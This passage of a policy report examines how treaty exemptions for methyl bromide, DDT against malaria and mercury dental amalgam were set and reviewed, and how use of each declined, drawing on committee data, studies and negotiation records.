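The United States received 60% of the total in 2005, equal to 37% of its baseline use in 1991. The quantities were contentious, and the Parties held two extraordinary meetings to settle the allocations for 2005 and 2006. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for the following year. As with essential uses, the Parties should permit new production only when stocks are insufficient. The panel's answer to such objections is that stocks are private property, that owners may hold some of them for other exempt uses or countries, and that commerce needs some reserve. This is reasonable up to a point,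 but it is hard to explain a reserve larger than a year's exemption as a working minimum.

Governments also requested more than their users needed. The countries that reported their use for 2005 consumed about 11,500 tonnes, or 72% of what the Parties had authorised for them.

The total still fell every year until 2019, when about 34 tonnes remained. At an extraordinary meeting in 2004, the Parties asked governments seeking further exemptions to submit plans for ending their critical uses and avoiding any increase in consumption. The committee used the last approved quantity as the baseline for each new request, so a user who had managed with less one year could not easily ask for more the next. Governments made most of the cuts, however, before requests reached the committee. Wolverton found that American growers asked for far more than their government nominated. For 2010 the EPA nominated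 28% of what Florida's strawberry growers requested but all of what California's growers requested, mainly because California's rules restricted the substitutes.

Progress also varied greatly under the same rules. The European Community's exemption fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to 245 tonnes in 2008, the last year it received one, while the United States received exemptions until 2016. When a user's own government helps to set the cap, how quickly the cap shrinks evidently depends on that government.

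Canada was the last industrialised country to receive an exemption, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Growers elsewhere had successfully switched to other fumigants, but the provincial government would not allow these because of concerns about groundwater. The Parties authorised 2.85 tonnes for 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*). That June, Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) that Canada's pesticide regulator had cancelled soil fumigation but still allowed the gas in warehouses and transport containers. No country submitted a critical-use nomination in 2026.

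Developing countries followed a similar course from a lower starting point. By the 2015 deadline, they had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses, largely using money from the treaty's fund for developing countries. Their critical-use exemptions fell from 333 tonnes in 2015 to 19 in 2023.

These figures cover only what governments report. The committee thinks unreported stocks could total about 1,000 tonnes, and atmospheric scientists have found unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

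### Whether growers would have lost as much as they said

Economists questioned the nominations from the beginning. DeCanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide Under the Montreal Protocol*, argued that market effects would make users' losses smaller than the nominations stated. A typical nomination estimated one farm's losses at a fixed crop price. But if every grower lost the fumigant at once, harvests would shrink and prices would rise, so consumers would bear part of the cost. DeCanio and Norman also estimated how much governments were in effect willing to pay to protect the ozone layer. They concluded that the phase-out could proceed with considerably fewer exemptions than governments had requested.

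The argument depends on competitors not replacing the lost supply. If Mexican growers could supply more strawberries at the old price, California growers would bear most of the loss themselves. The EPA did not analyse this, and Wolverton, an economist at the agency, considers it a real source of uncertainty.

She compared the EPA's forecasts for California strawberries from 2006 to 2010 with what happened. Workable substitutes seem to have arrived sooner and reduced yields less than the agency expected. Growers who switched did not lose much production in the main growing areas. The EPA had deliberately made cautious assumptions because published estimates of yield loss varied widely, and it kept the same estimates for all five seasons. Some of that caution was justified, because state restrictions kept growers from using competitive substitutes and new plant diseases appeared after some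 growers gave up methyl bromide.

Both studies suggest that the exemption was larger than necessary, at least in its early years. Its size was due partly to a lack of substitutes and partly to a procedure in which the growers who wanted the fumigant supplied much of the cost data.

### An exemption without a ceiling

Seidel, Huang and Andersen (2016) explain in *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption* that the Parties excluded quarantine and pre-shipment use from the controls from the start because many countries' import rules require methyl bromide. Quarantine treatments target specific pests that a country wants to keep out. Pre-shipment treatments deal with ordinary pests shortly before export, to meet official requirements. Governments must report the quantities and take steps to reduce emissions, but they don't have to show that substitutes are lacking.

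Quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide remained around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, and 17 countries accounted for about 94% of it, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2023). In 2005, authorised critical uses were still more than 1.5 times as large. By 2024, quarantine and pre-shipment use was about 2,000 times as large as the critical uses authorised for industrialised countries, and it made up nearly all reported use outside chemical manufacturing.

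Flat tonnage may understate the progress, because trade grew over the same period. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) cites preliminary evidence that use per unit of trade has fallen. Total use has dropped by about 20% in recent years, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report*. Countries reported 7,968 tonnes for 2023 and slightly more for 2024, with the United States and India together using about 40%.

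The remaining emissions matter more than those from the last CFC inhalers did. The panel estimates them at 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year and notes that the amount of methyl bromide in the air stopped falling around 2019. Eliminating these emissions would do more in the short term to reduce ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere than any other step still available, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024).

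### Why quarantine use lasted longer

Quarantine is harder than preparing a strawberry field because a few surviving insects in a shipment may start an infestation in a new country, while a grower can tolerate some surviving worms and weeds. In 2003 the international body for plant health called for keeping methyl bromide for critical quarantine treatments until suitable alternatives existed, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide*. The treaty's methyl bromide committee still expects many countries to need it for particular quarantine pests in the long term.

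The committee is much less accepting of pre-shipment use. It considers several substitutes, including heat, cold, irradiation and other gases, safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective. The Ozone Secretariat reported in 2024 that they could replace 30 to 40% of all quarantine and pre-shipment use, or 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year. If that is right, a lack of substitutes could account for at most 60 to 70% of the tonnage. The estimate predates the latest figures, and users may already have made some of the easy replacements.

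Importing countries' rules explain much of the rest. An exporter can't use even an excellent substitute until the buyer's government accepts it. India requires methyl bromide for imported logs, and Uruguay's use rose to 142 tonnes in 2022 as its log exports to India grew, then fell to 78 tonnes the next year as those exports declined. New Zealand has approved ethanedinitrile, another fumigant, for export logs, but its trading partners still have to accept it. The treatment required for the same pest can also differ from place to place. Exporters in Yokohama heat used cars to 60°C for ten minutes to kill the brown marmorated stink bug, whereas Kenya relies on methyl bromide.

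Governments can change such rules when they want to. China used about 300 tonnes of methyl bromide a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014, but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching almost entirely to heat treatment. Japan has cut its use partly by reviewing its list of quarantine pests and removing some species.

New Zealand made the largest cut without any treaty cap. Its use of methyl bromide had grown sharply with log exports, according to a 2021 statement on the New Zealand news site Scoop that welcomed the national regulator's decision to phase out the gas. Reported consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 tonnes in 2022 and was 26 tonnes in 2024. Exporters instead treated logs with phosphine in ships' holds or stripped off the bark, where many of the pests live. Stricter exposure limits led ports to capture methyl bromide after use, which doubled the cost of fumigation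 and made removing bark competitive. Some of the use only moved elsewhere, because some ships now fumigate their logs on arrival in India.

New Zealand's experience shows that costs and domestic rules can also reduce use without a cap in the treaty. The best evidence that the cap mattered comes from nursery soil. The United States is the only country that classifies fumigating soil for nursery plants as quarantine use. Elsewhere it was a controlled use, and it ended through the critical-use process. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports a 2009 estimate that American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine exemption. Their use appears to have fallen since, but the panel's methyl bromide committee has no accurate information about it. Canada had to submit a formal nomination to justify fewer than 3 tonnes for its strawberry nursery. The comparison is imperfect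 because soils, pests and local rules differ, but the two countries used the fumigant for much the same job under different legal categories.

The cap and the annual review therefore probably sped up the phase-out of soil fumigation, mainly by making governments request less each year. A similar cap on pre-shipment use would probably work, since substitutes exist. A cap on strict quarantine use would achieve less unless importing countries changed their rules at the same time, because exporters would otherwise lose access to those markets. The committee has suggested limiting the exemption to quarantine, which would make pre-shipment use subject to controls.

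Supply may tighten before the Parties act. Only five countries still produce methyl bromide for these uses, and India and the United States make more than three-quarters of it. The only American producer has announced that it will stop at the end of 2026, so American fumigators will have to rely on stocks or imports.

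## DDT against malaria, an exemption without an end date

DDT is a synthetic insecticide that came into wide use during the Second World War. The Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, still lets countries use it against insects that carry disease, which today means the mosquitoes that spread malaria. This exemption has no cap or expiry date, yet reported use of DDT fell by 94% between 2008 and 2023. Quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide, which is also uncapped, has fallen by only about a fifth. Use under an open-ended exemption can evidently fall a great deal, but most of the reasons for DDT's decline lie outside the treaty.

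South Africa's experience is also close to a test of early withdrawal. Two of its provinces stopped using DDT in 1996, while it still worked, and the country returned to it about four years later during an epidemic.

### Why DDT's persistence is both useful and harmful

Health workers spray DDT on the inside walls and ceilings of homes, a method called indoor residual spraying. Mosquitoes that rest on these surfaces pick up a lethal dose. Residents may still get bitten, but after a mosquito takes in the malaria parasite, the parasite usually needs more than a week to develop before the mosquito can pass it on. A treated wall will often kill the mosquito before then. Spraying therefore protects the whole community more than any one person, and it works best when teams reach nearly every house.

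The protection lasts only as long as the insecticide stays active on the wall. DDT is cheap, and it stays active for months, so teams can visit less often. The same stability is a hazard outside the house, where DDT breaks down very slowly, spreads far from where people use it, and builds up in the fat of humans and animals. According to *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025), a review by current and former advisers to the Convention, some studies have linked house spraying to contamination of the surrounding environment, but DDT levels in air, breast milk and blood declined worldwide between 2000 and 2019.

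An insecticide can last for months on a wall without persisting for decades in the environment. Most of the newest spraying products, like DDT, stay active for a long time. DDT's persistence was a stronger reason to keep it when the alternatives wore off quickly.

### What Annex B requires

The Convention lists most of its chemicals in Annex A, for elimination. It lists DDT in Annex B, for restriction, and makes the control of disease-carrying insects an "acceptable purpose". A country may use DDT for this purpose when safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available, and it must follow the recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO). As under the Montreal Protocol, a country may therefore keep using the chemical solely because the substitutes are too expensive.

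A country that wants to make or use DDT notifies the secretariat, which adds the country's name to the public DDT Register. Every three years, the country fills in a questionnaire on how much DDT it made or used. An expert group that the Parties set up in 2005 reviews this information every two years and advises the Conference of the Parties on whether the world still needs DDT.

WHO regards DDT as a last resort and expects a government to analyse every other option before choosing it. The government does this analysis itself, no committee has to approve the result, and nobody sets how many tonnes the government may use. The periodic review covers only whether the exemption as a whole should continue.

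Countries have not always met even these light duties. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 without ever joining the register. According to *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*, North Korea was producing about 160 tonnes a year in the 2000s, mainly for farming, a use the Convention does not allow. Van den Berg and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports of illegal trade.

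The Stockholm Convention once allowed other uses of DDT through specific exemptions, which lapse after five years. The main use was making dicofol, a pesticide against mites, which took 80 to 90% of China's DDT output in the early 2000s. By May 2009 no country was registered for any of these exemptions, so under the Convention's rules no country could register for them again. The exemption for disease control has no such rule, and a country can join its register at any time, as Zimbabwe did in 2018 and the Federated States of Micronesia in 2020.

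The lack of an end date was a political choice as well as a matter of legal form. More than 125 governments attended the fifth Conference of the Parties in April 2011, according to IISD's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011). The European Union wanted the decision to include a timeline for DDT, but the African countries and India refused, according to Africa Fighting Malaria, a campaign group that strongly supported them. India, then by far the largest user, later made most of the cuts without a deadline.

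### South Africa's early withdrawal

South Africa began spraying houses in the 1930s and adopted DDT in 1946. Fifty years later, two of its three malarial provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticides. According to *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012), they switched because communities disliked DDT. The provinces had good reason to think the change was safe, because deltamethrin, the pyrethroid they chose, had proved just as effective as DDT at the time.

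Within a few years *Anopheles funestus*, one of southern Africa's main malaria carriers, had returned to northern KwaZulu-Natal, where earlier control campaigns had eliminated it. Researchers found resistance to pyrethroids there, with 11 to 50% of the mosquitoes in their samples resistant to permethrin, another insecticide of that class. About 5% carried malaria parasites at the stage that infects people. DDT killed all the mosquitoes they tested.

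South Africa recorded 63,663 malaria cases and 453 deaths in 2000. The worst-affected area had seven times as many cases as in 1994. *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group* (Mouatcho, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2007) attributes the increase mainly to the return of *An. funestus*. The national health department brought DDT back. In KwaZulu-Natal, spray teams used it only in traditional mud houses and kept using pyrethroids in brick and cement houses. National cases fell by 60% in a year, to 25,731, and deaths fell to 114.

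The recovery cannot be credited to DDT alone, because health authorities changed several other things at about the same time. The drug that KwaZulu-Natal used against malaria, sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, was also failing. Parasite resistance to it had been growing since the mid-1990s and had reached about 80% by 2000. Patients whose treatment fails stay infectious for longer, so the failing drug probably made the epidemic worse. In 2001 the province switched to Coartem, a combination that includes a fast-acting artemisinin drug. South Africa, Mozambique and Swaziland (now Eswatini) were also running a joint programme that sprayed houses and supplied better drugs on both sides of the border.

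Provincial figures from Moonasar and colleagues show where the fall took place.

| Malaria cases | 2000 | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal | 41,786 | 9,473 | 380 |
| Limpopo and Mpumalanga together | 21,877 | 16,258 | 6,361 |
| South Africa | 63,663 | 25,731 | 6,741 |

KwaZulu-Natal accounts for 85% of the national fall in cases between 2000 and 2001. Its cases dropped by 77%, compared with 26% in the other two provinces. The new insecticide policy, the new drug and the cross-border programme all coincided there, which makes their effects hard to separate. Limpopo, which was not part of the 1996 switch, kept the failing drug until 2004 and had the smallest improvement over the decade. The drug may have mattered a great deal, or Limpopo may have kept importing cases from Zimbabwe and Mozambique, which is the explanation Moonasar and colleagues suggest. They list all of these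 factors as causes of the decline but do not estimate how much each contributed.

The evidence that pyrethroid resistance helped cause the epidemic is stronger than the evidence on what ended it. Researchers found the resistant mosquitoes and showed that they carried the parasite and that DDT killed them. A 2005 follow-up at Mamfene, a village in the worst-hit area, is consistent with this. Of 220 mosquitoes that Mouatcho and colleagues identified from pyrethroid-sprayed houses, only two were *An. funestus*. DDT therefore probably contributed substantially to ending the epidemic, though nobody can say how much. Another insecticide that still killed *An. funestus* might have worked just as well.

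The 2005 survey also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a substitute is failing. The other 218 mosquitoes belonged to a lookalike species that feeds mostly on animals. Some of their offspring survived deltamethrin. A standard test found malaria parasites in 13% of the females, but a more specific test found none. Without the species identification and the second test, the authorities might have changed insecticides again to fight a harmless mosquito.

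The substitute was adequate in 1996 but no longer worked well enough three years later, and no assessment at the time of the switch could have ruled that out. South Africa recovered partly because it could still buy DDT and still had teams who knew how to spray it. A country that had closed its only factory or disbanded its teams would have had a much harder time. This is a good reason to keep a fallback for some years after a withdrawal, but a weaker reason never to withdraw, because mosquitoes can become resistant to DDT too. In 2002 researchers found DDT resistance in the same region in *Anopheles arabiensis*, the other main carrier.

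### How use fell without a deadline

DDT use in Africa rose steeply until 2008 as countries expanded their spraying programmes, according to *Global Trends in the Use of Insecticides to Control Vector-Borne Diseases*. In that year, four years after the Convention came into force, the world used 6,170 tonnes. Van den Berg and colleagues report 3,441 tonnes for 2009 and a gradual decline to 369 tonnes in 2023.

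The drop in 2009 may be partly an artefact, because the figures up to 2008 come from a separate WHO survey and the later ones come from the reports of the Convention's expert group. Some of the drop was certainly real, because Ethiopia used 1,445 tonnes in 2008 and switched to deltamethrin the following year. Even measured from 2009, use fell by 89%.

India accounted for most of the long decline in DDT use. Use in the remaining countries was much smaller and stayed roughly constant, so the fall in the world total overstates progress elsewhere. Zimbabwe alone averaged 158 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023. If it used about that much in 2023, its share was more than two-fifths of that year's world total.

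The countries that stopped had various reasons, which van den Berg and colleagues gathered from official reports and consultations.

| Country | Last reported use | Main reason for stopping or continuing | Position on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 2008 | A court order, later lifted | Staying, with DDT as a last resort |
| Ethiopia | 2009 | Mosquitoes resistant to DDT | Planning to leave |
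| Mauritius | 2010 | Malaria eliminated | Considering leaving |
| Eswatini | 2015 | Adopted other insecticides | Staying, in case of outbreaks |
| Namibia | 2020 | Mosquitoes resistant to DDT | Withdrawal pending |
| Zambia | 2020 | Moved to other insecticides | Withdrawal pending |
| India | 2023 | Resistance, bed nets, other insecticides and national policy | Said it would stop using DDT in April 2025 |
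| South Africa | 2023 | Alternatives cost more and are harder to procure | Wants to stop as soon as it can |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 | Cost, and fear of resistance to the alternatives | Intends to keep DDT as a last option |

Resistance was probably the most important reason. India also used DDT, around 1,000 tonnes a year in the mid-2000s, against the sandflies that spread visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. It gave up that use in 2016 because the sandflies had become resistant. In these cases the exempted product stopped working, which is different from a substitute becoming good enough. CFCs continued to work as propellants for asthma drugs, so inhaler makers had no comparable reason to give them up.

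Resistance can also be a reason to keep DDT. Mosquitoes that resist one insecticide often resist all the others in its class, so health programmes try to alternate between classes or use different ones in different houses. South Africa and Zimbabwe use DDT this way. Between 2018 and 2023, 86% of the 66 countries that tested their malaria mosquitoes found resistance to at least one class, so an extra class is valuable. But some mosquitoes resist both DDT and pyrethroids, so alternating between those two is pointless. Van den Berg and colleagues add that there is too little evidence to tell whether such strategies work.

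Before 2017, only two classes of insecticide for house spraying, pyrethroids and carbamates, had passed WHO's checks on safety, effectiveness and manufacturing quality. Four more classes have since passed. The number of approved active ingredients rose from five in 2004 to ten in 2024, and the number of products from 15 to 29. Several of the new products have shown promising results in pilot studies in South Africa, so the country's continued use of DDT is probably not due to a lack of other effective insecticides.

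### Why countries stay on the register after they stop

Twenty-one countries have joined the register since 2004, and eight of them had left by 2025. None of the eight was using DDT when it left, and five had last used it before 2004. Of the 13 that remained, only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe reported any use in 2023.

A government can stay on the DDT register by doing little more than answering a questionnaire every three years, but leaving requires a formal change of policy, which officials have little reason to hurry once spraying has stopped. Some governments also want DDT available for emergencies. Mauritius has no malaria left but keeps five tonnes in case the disease returns, although the stock is so old that it may no longer work well. Uganda remains on the register even though it has no stock.

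This caution is understandable after what happened in South Africa. A country that left the register could presumably rejoin, but it would be doing so in the middle of an outbreak. It would also have to find a supplier, as would a country that had stayed registered. Registration therefore seems to have little practical value as insurance, and the length of the register is a poor measure of how much the world depends on DDT.

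Since 2022 the Convention's secretariat and expert group have consulted the countries still on the DDT register about phase-out plans. Madagascar, the Marshall Islands, Mozambique, Venezuela and Yemen have since withdrawn from it. Their withdrawals did not reduce DDT use, because none of the five had used it since Mozambique stopped in 2015. The consultations may have been more useful for learning what the countries still using DDT need. Countries in southern Africa asked for help with registering and testing new products, and van den Berg and colleagues think DDT use would have ended sooner if countries had received such support earlier.

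### What switching costs

South Africa and Zimbabwe report cost as their main obstacle. Van den Berg and colleagues base their estimate of it on a 2022 analysis of spraying programmes that the United States supported in 13 African countries. Protecting one person for a year cost $7.69 on average. The newest insecticides made up 25.5% of that, or about $1.96.

These insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT, so enough DDT for the same job would cost $0.46 to $0.89 per person. If wages, transport and equipment costs stay the same, spraying with DDT costs $6.19 to $6.62 per person, and switching from DDT to these insecticides adds $1.07 to $1.50, or roughly 16 to 24%.

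The increase is much smaller than the difference in insecticide prices because most of the money pays for other things. A programme with a fixed budget would still have to stop protecting 14 to 20% of the people it covers. The share of people at risk of malaria who live in homes sprayed with any insecticide has already fallen, from 5.3% in 2010 to 1.6% in 2023, largely because costs rose and budgets did not.

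Pyrethroids cost about half as much as DDT, so DDT has a price advantage only where mosquitoes have become resistant to pyrethroids. In some countries, insecticide-treated bed nets also cost much less per person than spraying. By 2024, 77% of the nets that countries received combined a pyrethroid with a second ingredient, either another insecticide or a chemical that partly or fully restores the pyrethroid's effect on resistant mosquitoes.

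The estimate leaves out some costs on both sides. Some of the newest products last long enough to need fewer spraying rounds, which would narrow the gap. DDT also has costs outside the spraying budget, such as disposing of expired stock and any harm to health. Nobody has yet published a full comparison that includes these indirect costs.

Protecting a million people with the newest insecticides would cost $1.1 million to $1.5 million more a year. That is a small sum for an international fund, but donors are cutting back. Global spending on malaria was $4 billion in 2023, less than half of the $8.3 billion that WHO's targets required. The United States abruptly ended funding for essential malaria work in 2025, and country allocations from the Global Fund, the main international financier, are on average 18% lower for 2026 to 2028, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). South Africa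 pays for almost all of its own malaria programme, so aid cuts affect it less directly, but its health ministry must find the extra money in a budget that also covers every other disease.

### The health risks on each side

In 2011 WHO assessed the health risks of spraying homes with DDT and found that exposure in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, especially for unborn children, breastfed infants and the workers who spray. The joint secretariat of the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties cites DDT's links to cancer and reproductive harm (BRS Conventions' *Collective Action against DDT*).

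These findings justify concern, but they don't establish a number of illnesses or deaths. Exceeding a level of potential concern means that harm is possible, without showing how many children were affected or how badly. Any harm may also take years to appear, and by then it is difficult to separate from other causes.

Malaria harms people quickly and visibly. It caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths worldwide in 2024, mostly among African children, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026). During South Africa's epidemic in 2000, about one in 140 recorded cases was fatal. Where transmission is intense and the only alternative to DDT is leaving houses unsprayed, the case for spraying is strong.

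That is rarely the only alternative now. Where another insecticide works, the choice is between the possible harm from DDT and an extra $1.07 to $1.50 per person. Most people would probably pay that to keep DDT out of breast milk. The case for DDT then depends on whether anyone will provide the money, since a programme that switches without extra funding may leave some homes unsprayed. But researchers know much less about the long-term effects of the substitutes than about those of DDT, and countries still lack good ways to dispose of worn-out nets.

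The risks and benefits of DDT fall largely on the same people, which was not true of CFC inhalers. South Africa sprays it on mud or unplastered walls, so the residents of its poorer homes get both the protection and the exposure. Public dislike of DDT led to the withdrawal in 1996. In June 2026, some residents of Mpumalanga were still refusing to let spray teams in because they doubted the insecticide's safety, according to TerraDaily's *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa*. The article does not name the insecticide, so the refusals may have had little to do with DDT.

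The same article describes conditions in which governments will be reluctant to experiment. After heavy rain, Mpumalanga had four times as many malaria cases in January 2026 as in January 2025. Zimbabwe recorded 65,399 cases in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the same quarter of 2025.

### One factory and the review in 2027

HIL (India) Limited, a state-owned company, is the only known producer of DDT and has one remaining DDT plant, in Maharashtra. China stopped production in 2008, and HIL closed its second production site in 2018. World output fell from 6,269 tonnes in 2005 to 309 tonnes in 2023. In mid-2024 India stopped making DDT for its own use, and since then the plant has produced it only for export to a few African countries, including South Africa and Zimbabwe.

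India therefore has to decide how long to keep a factory open for other countries' malaria programmes. It has asked for clear guidance, but its customers cannot easily give any. South Africa says it will stop using DDT when alternatives are affordable and available, and Zimbabwe has set no date. These countries may run out of DDT before they have registered and paid for replacements if the plant closes too soon, but they can put off switching by buying cheap DDT if it stays open indefinitely. Van den Berg and colleagues expect that, without outside help, some countries will keep using DDT for as long as it kills their mosquitoes and someone supplies it.

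A last large production run could bridge the gap, as the Parties to the Montreal Protocol once considered for CFC inhalers, but it would be risky for DDT. Stocks lose potency with age, and they could easily become hazardous waste if mosquitoes developed resistance before the DDT was used. Ethiopia and Eswatini are already struggling to destroy old DDT safely.

With support from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, HIL has largely moved to making bed nets and a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae. A producer with something else to sell has less reason to defend the exemption, which may help explain why India could move away from DDT so quickly after resisting a timeline in 2011.

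The Parties last reviewed the exemption in April 2025. Many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT and could not phase it out that year, according to IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The Conference concluded that continued use was justified "only in a few specific settings" and encouraged users to adopt other sprays and nets. It set no end date and adopted the decision on the day the item came up, whereas it spent several days negotiating exemptions for newly listed chemicals.

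Countries on the register were due to meet again in Geneva from 5 to 7 May 2026 to work on phase-out plans, with funding from the European Union, according to the Stockholm Convention's *4th meeting of the Intersessional Process of consultations on DDT (IP4)*. The expert group scheduled a meeting for 14 to 16 September to assess the alternatives and prepare recommendations (Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*). Both meetings will inform the next Conference, in 2027, when the Parties will again decide whether DDT is needed. Agreeing on a date for the last Indian export and funding the replacements would probably do more to end DDT use than another general finding on whether it is needed.

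## Mercury dental fillings and the dentist's exception

Dental amalgam is a filling material made from liquid mercury, silver and other metals. Dentists have used it for more than 150 years, and it is still common in English public dentistry and in many poorer countries. In November 2025 the Parties to the Minamata Convention, a 2013 treaty on mercury, agreed to end the manufacture and trade of amalgam by 2034, except when a dentist considers it necessary for a patient. Like the exemption for DDT, this one has no cap or expiry date, but it leaves the decision to each dentist instead of to governments.

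### Where the mercury goes

An average filling contains about 0.6 grams of mercury, according to Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win*. Most of the mercury that escapes into the environment comes from crematoria, where heat vaporises the metal, which later settles on land or washes into rivers and the sea. A 2017 report estimated that fillings had released 1,297 kilograms of mercury in Zambia, about the amount in 2.2 million average fillings. *Dental Amalgam Set to Be Phased out by 2034* (Shetty, 2025) quotes the Convention's executive secretary, who also mentions the exposure of dental staff and the cost of disposing of the waste.

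Mercury can harm the developing brain, which is why the Convention has special rules for children and pregnant women. The case for ending amalgam use altogether is mainly environmental, so most of the benefit goes to people other than the patient.

### How the substitutes perform

The main substitute for amalgam is composite resin, a tooth-coloured material that hardens under a light. It is harder to use, as Bailey (2025) explains in *The long-term oral health consequences of an amalgam phase-out*. A dentist packs amalgam into the cavity under firm pressure, and it expands very slightly, which helps close gaps at the edges. Composite shrinks as it sets, so the dentist has to apply a bonding agent to stop it pulling away from the tooth. The surface must be clean and dry, ideally behind a rubber sheet that keeps saliva out. The dentist usually builds up the filling in layers, hardening each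 one. If gaps remain, decay can start again underneath.

Most of the older trials favoured amalgam. A Cochrane review of eight randomised trials found that composite fillings may fail almost twice as often as amalgam, although National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, notes that the evidence was of low certainty. In one trial that followed 1,748 fillings for up to seven years, 94.4% of the amalgam fillings survived, compared with 85.5% of the composites. *Is it the end of the road for dental amalgam?*, a 2008 review, reports this trial's results and also describes a study in which composites did slightly better over ten years, though the difference was not significant.

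The gap has probably narrowed since then. A later Cochrane review, *What are the benefits, risks and costs of different materials*, concludes that composites have improved, dentists have more experience with them, and fewer are likely to fail. *Economic evidence on provider-level implications of direct posterior amalgam alternatives* (Oesterreicher and Herz, 2026) reports that composite fillings in back teeth now commonly fail at 1 to 3% a year.

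Bailey doubts that such results apply to ordinary practice, because in trials the fillings are often placed by experts, in simple cavities and without time pressure. He cites surveys of British dentists and dental therapists, who reported much more trouble with composite.

| Share of British clinicians reporting | Amalgam | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence when a patient has trouble cooperating | 7% | 67% |
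| Little or no confidence when the cavity extends below the gum | 4% | 51% |
| Sensitive teeth after more than a tenth of fillings | 18% | 46% |
| Trapped food after more than a tenth of fillings | 14% | 42% |

Composite fillings also take British clinicians about 45% longer than amalgam. *Model‐Based Cost‐Effectiveness of Direct Restorations* (Bailey, Stone and colleagues, 2025) simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) who had one tooth filled at the age of 18. Starting with composite rather than amalgam cost the NHS £34 more per patient and cost patients who pay charges £70 more. The tooth also lasted 12 years less.

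That result depends on the assumption that composites fail two to three times as often as amalgam, which comes from the trial of 1,748 fillings published in 2007. Bailey and colleagues also tested a range of other failure rates. With the rate most favourable to composite, the two materials cost almost the same and the teeth lasted equally long, so amalgam's large advantage depends on the old data. Even at that rate, composite required 13 more minutes of treatment.

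Glass ionomer cements are another option, mainly for small cavities. Oesterreicher and Herz describe a four-country trial in which a strengthened version, called glass hybrid, cost less than composite and worked about as well over three years. Its longer-term durability is less certain.

Composite is an adequate substitute for most fillings if the dentist has the training, equipment and time to use it. It works least well in deep cavities and in patients who cannot keep still. Money and training would solve much of the problem, but no single material can yet replace amalgam everywhere.

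### From a phase-down to an end date

The original Convention required only a phase-down of amalgam. Each Party had to take at least two of nine listed measures, such as preventing tooth decay, teaching dental students to use the alternatives, or discouraging insurance policies that favoured amalgam. A Party could comply without cutting its use by any particular amount.

The Parties tightened these rules in 2022. They told governments to stop dentists from using mercury in bulk form, and they added protection for milk teeth, patients under 15, and pregnant or breastfeeding women. A government could provide this protection just by recommending against amalgam for these patients, and a dentist could still use amalgam if the patient needed it. In 2023 the Parties also required countries that still used amalgam to submit a plan or progress report every four years.

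Some governments went further on their own. The European Union prohibited most use of dental amalgam from 1 January 2025, with an exception for medical need and, according to Dental Tribune, temporary exemptions to give health systems time to adapt. Tanzania, Uganda and Gabon also have bans. By November 2025, about 50 countries had phased out amalgam, including all 27 EU members.

### The choice between 2030 and 2034

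African governments had proposed a global end date at two earlier conferences. They feared that their "porous borders" and "weak legislation" would make the continent a dumping ground for amalgam, and they lacked facilities to manage mercury waste safely. At the Geneva conference in November 2025, the United States, the EU, Brazil, the World Health Organization (WHO) and many others supported their proposal for 2030. American support reversed a long-held position.

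The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental meetings, gives the fullest account of the talks in its *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The United Kingdom, Iran and Singapore worried about what the alternatives would cost their national dental programmes. India objected to high prices and poor quality control, and Argentina wanted the Parties to consider how ready each country was to switch.

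A smaller negotiating group worked on the proposal all week. On the second day the group was stuck on both the date and the wording of any exceptions, according to Ripley, Laurens and colleagues (2025), in *Minamata COP-6 Highlights*. All but two Parties wanted 2030. One wanted 2034, and the other preferred no date. The Party that preferred no date eventually gave way, but the other would not move, so the group settled on 2034. The Parties adopted the decision on the last day to a standing ovation.

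The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the Party that insisted on 2034, but its closing analysis attributes the later date to several developed countries that had been slow to introduce alternatives. One delegate said that for such countries the issue was "not a question of science" but of administrative work and access to alternatives in rural areas. This suggests that the four extra years reflected the cost and difficulty of changing dental services more than any belief that composite fillings do not work.

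Lobbying probably mattered as well. FDI World Dental Federation, which represents national dental associations, and a dental research association campaigned for a later date and an exception, with support from manufacturers and the American Dental Association. They argue in FDI's *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025) that patients must not lose treatment where alternatives are "not yet available or viable", and that a rushed switch would widen inequalities in oral health. FDI credits its campaign with both results. But lobby groups have an incentive to overstate their influence, and the wording of the exception was already in the 2022 rule for children and pregnant women, so the campaigners only needed to have it applied to everyone.

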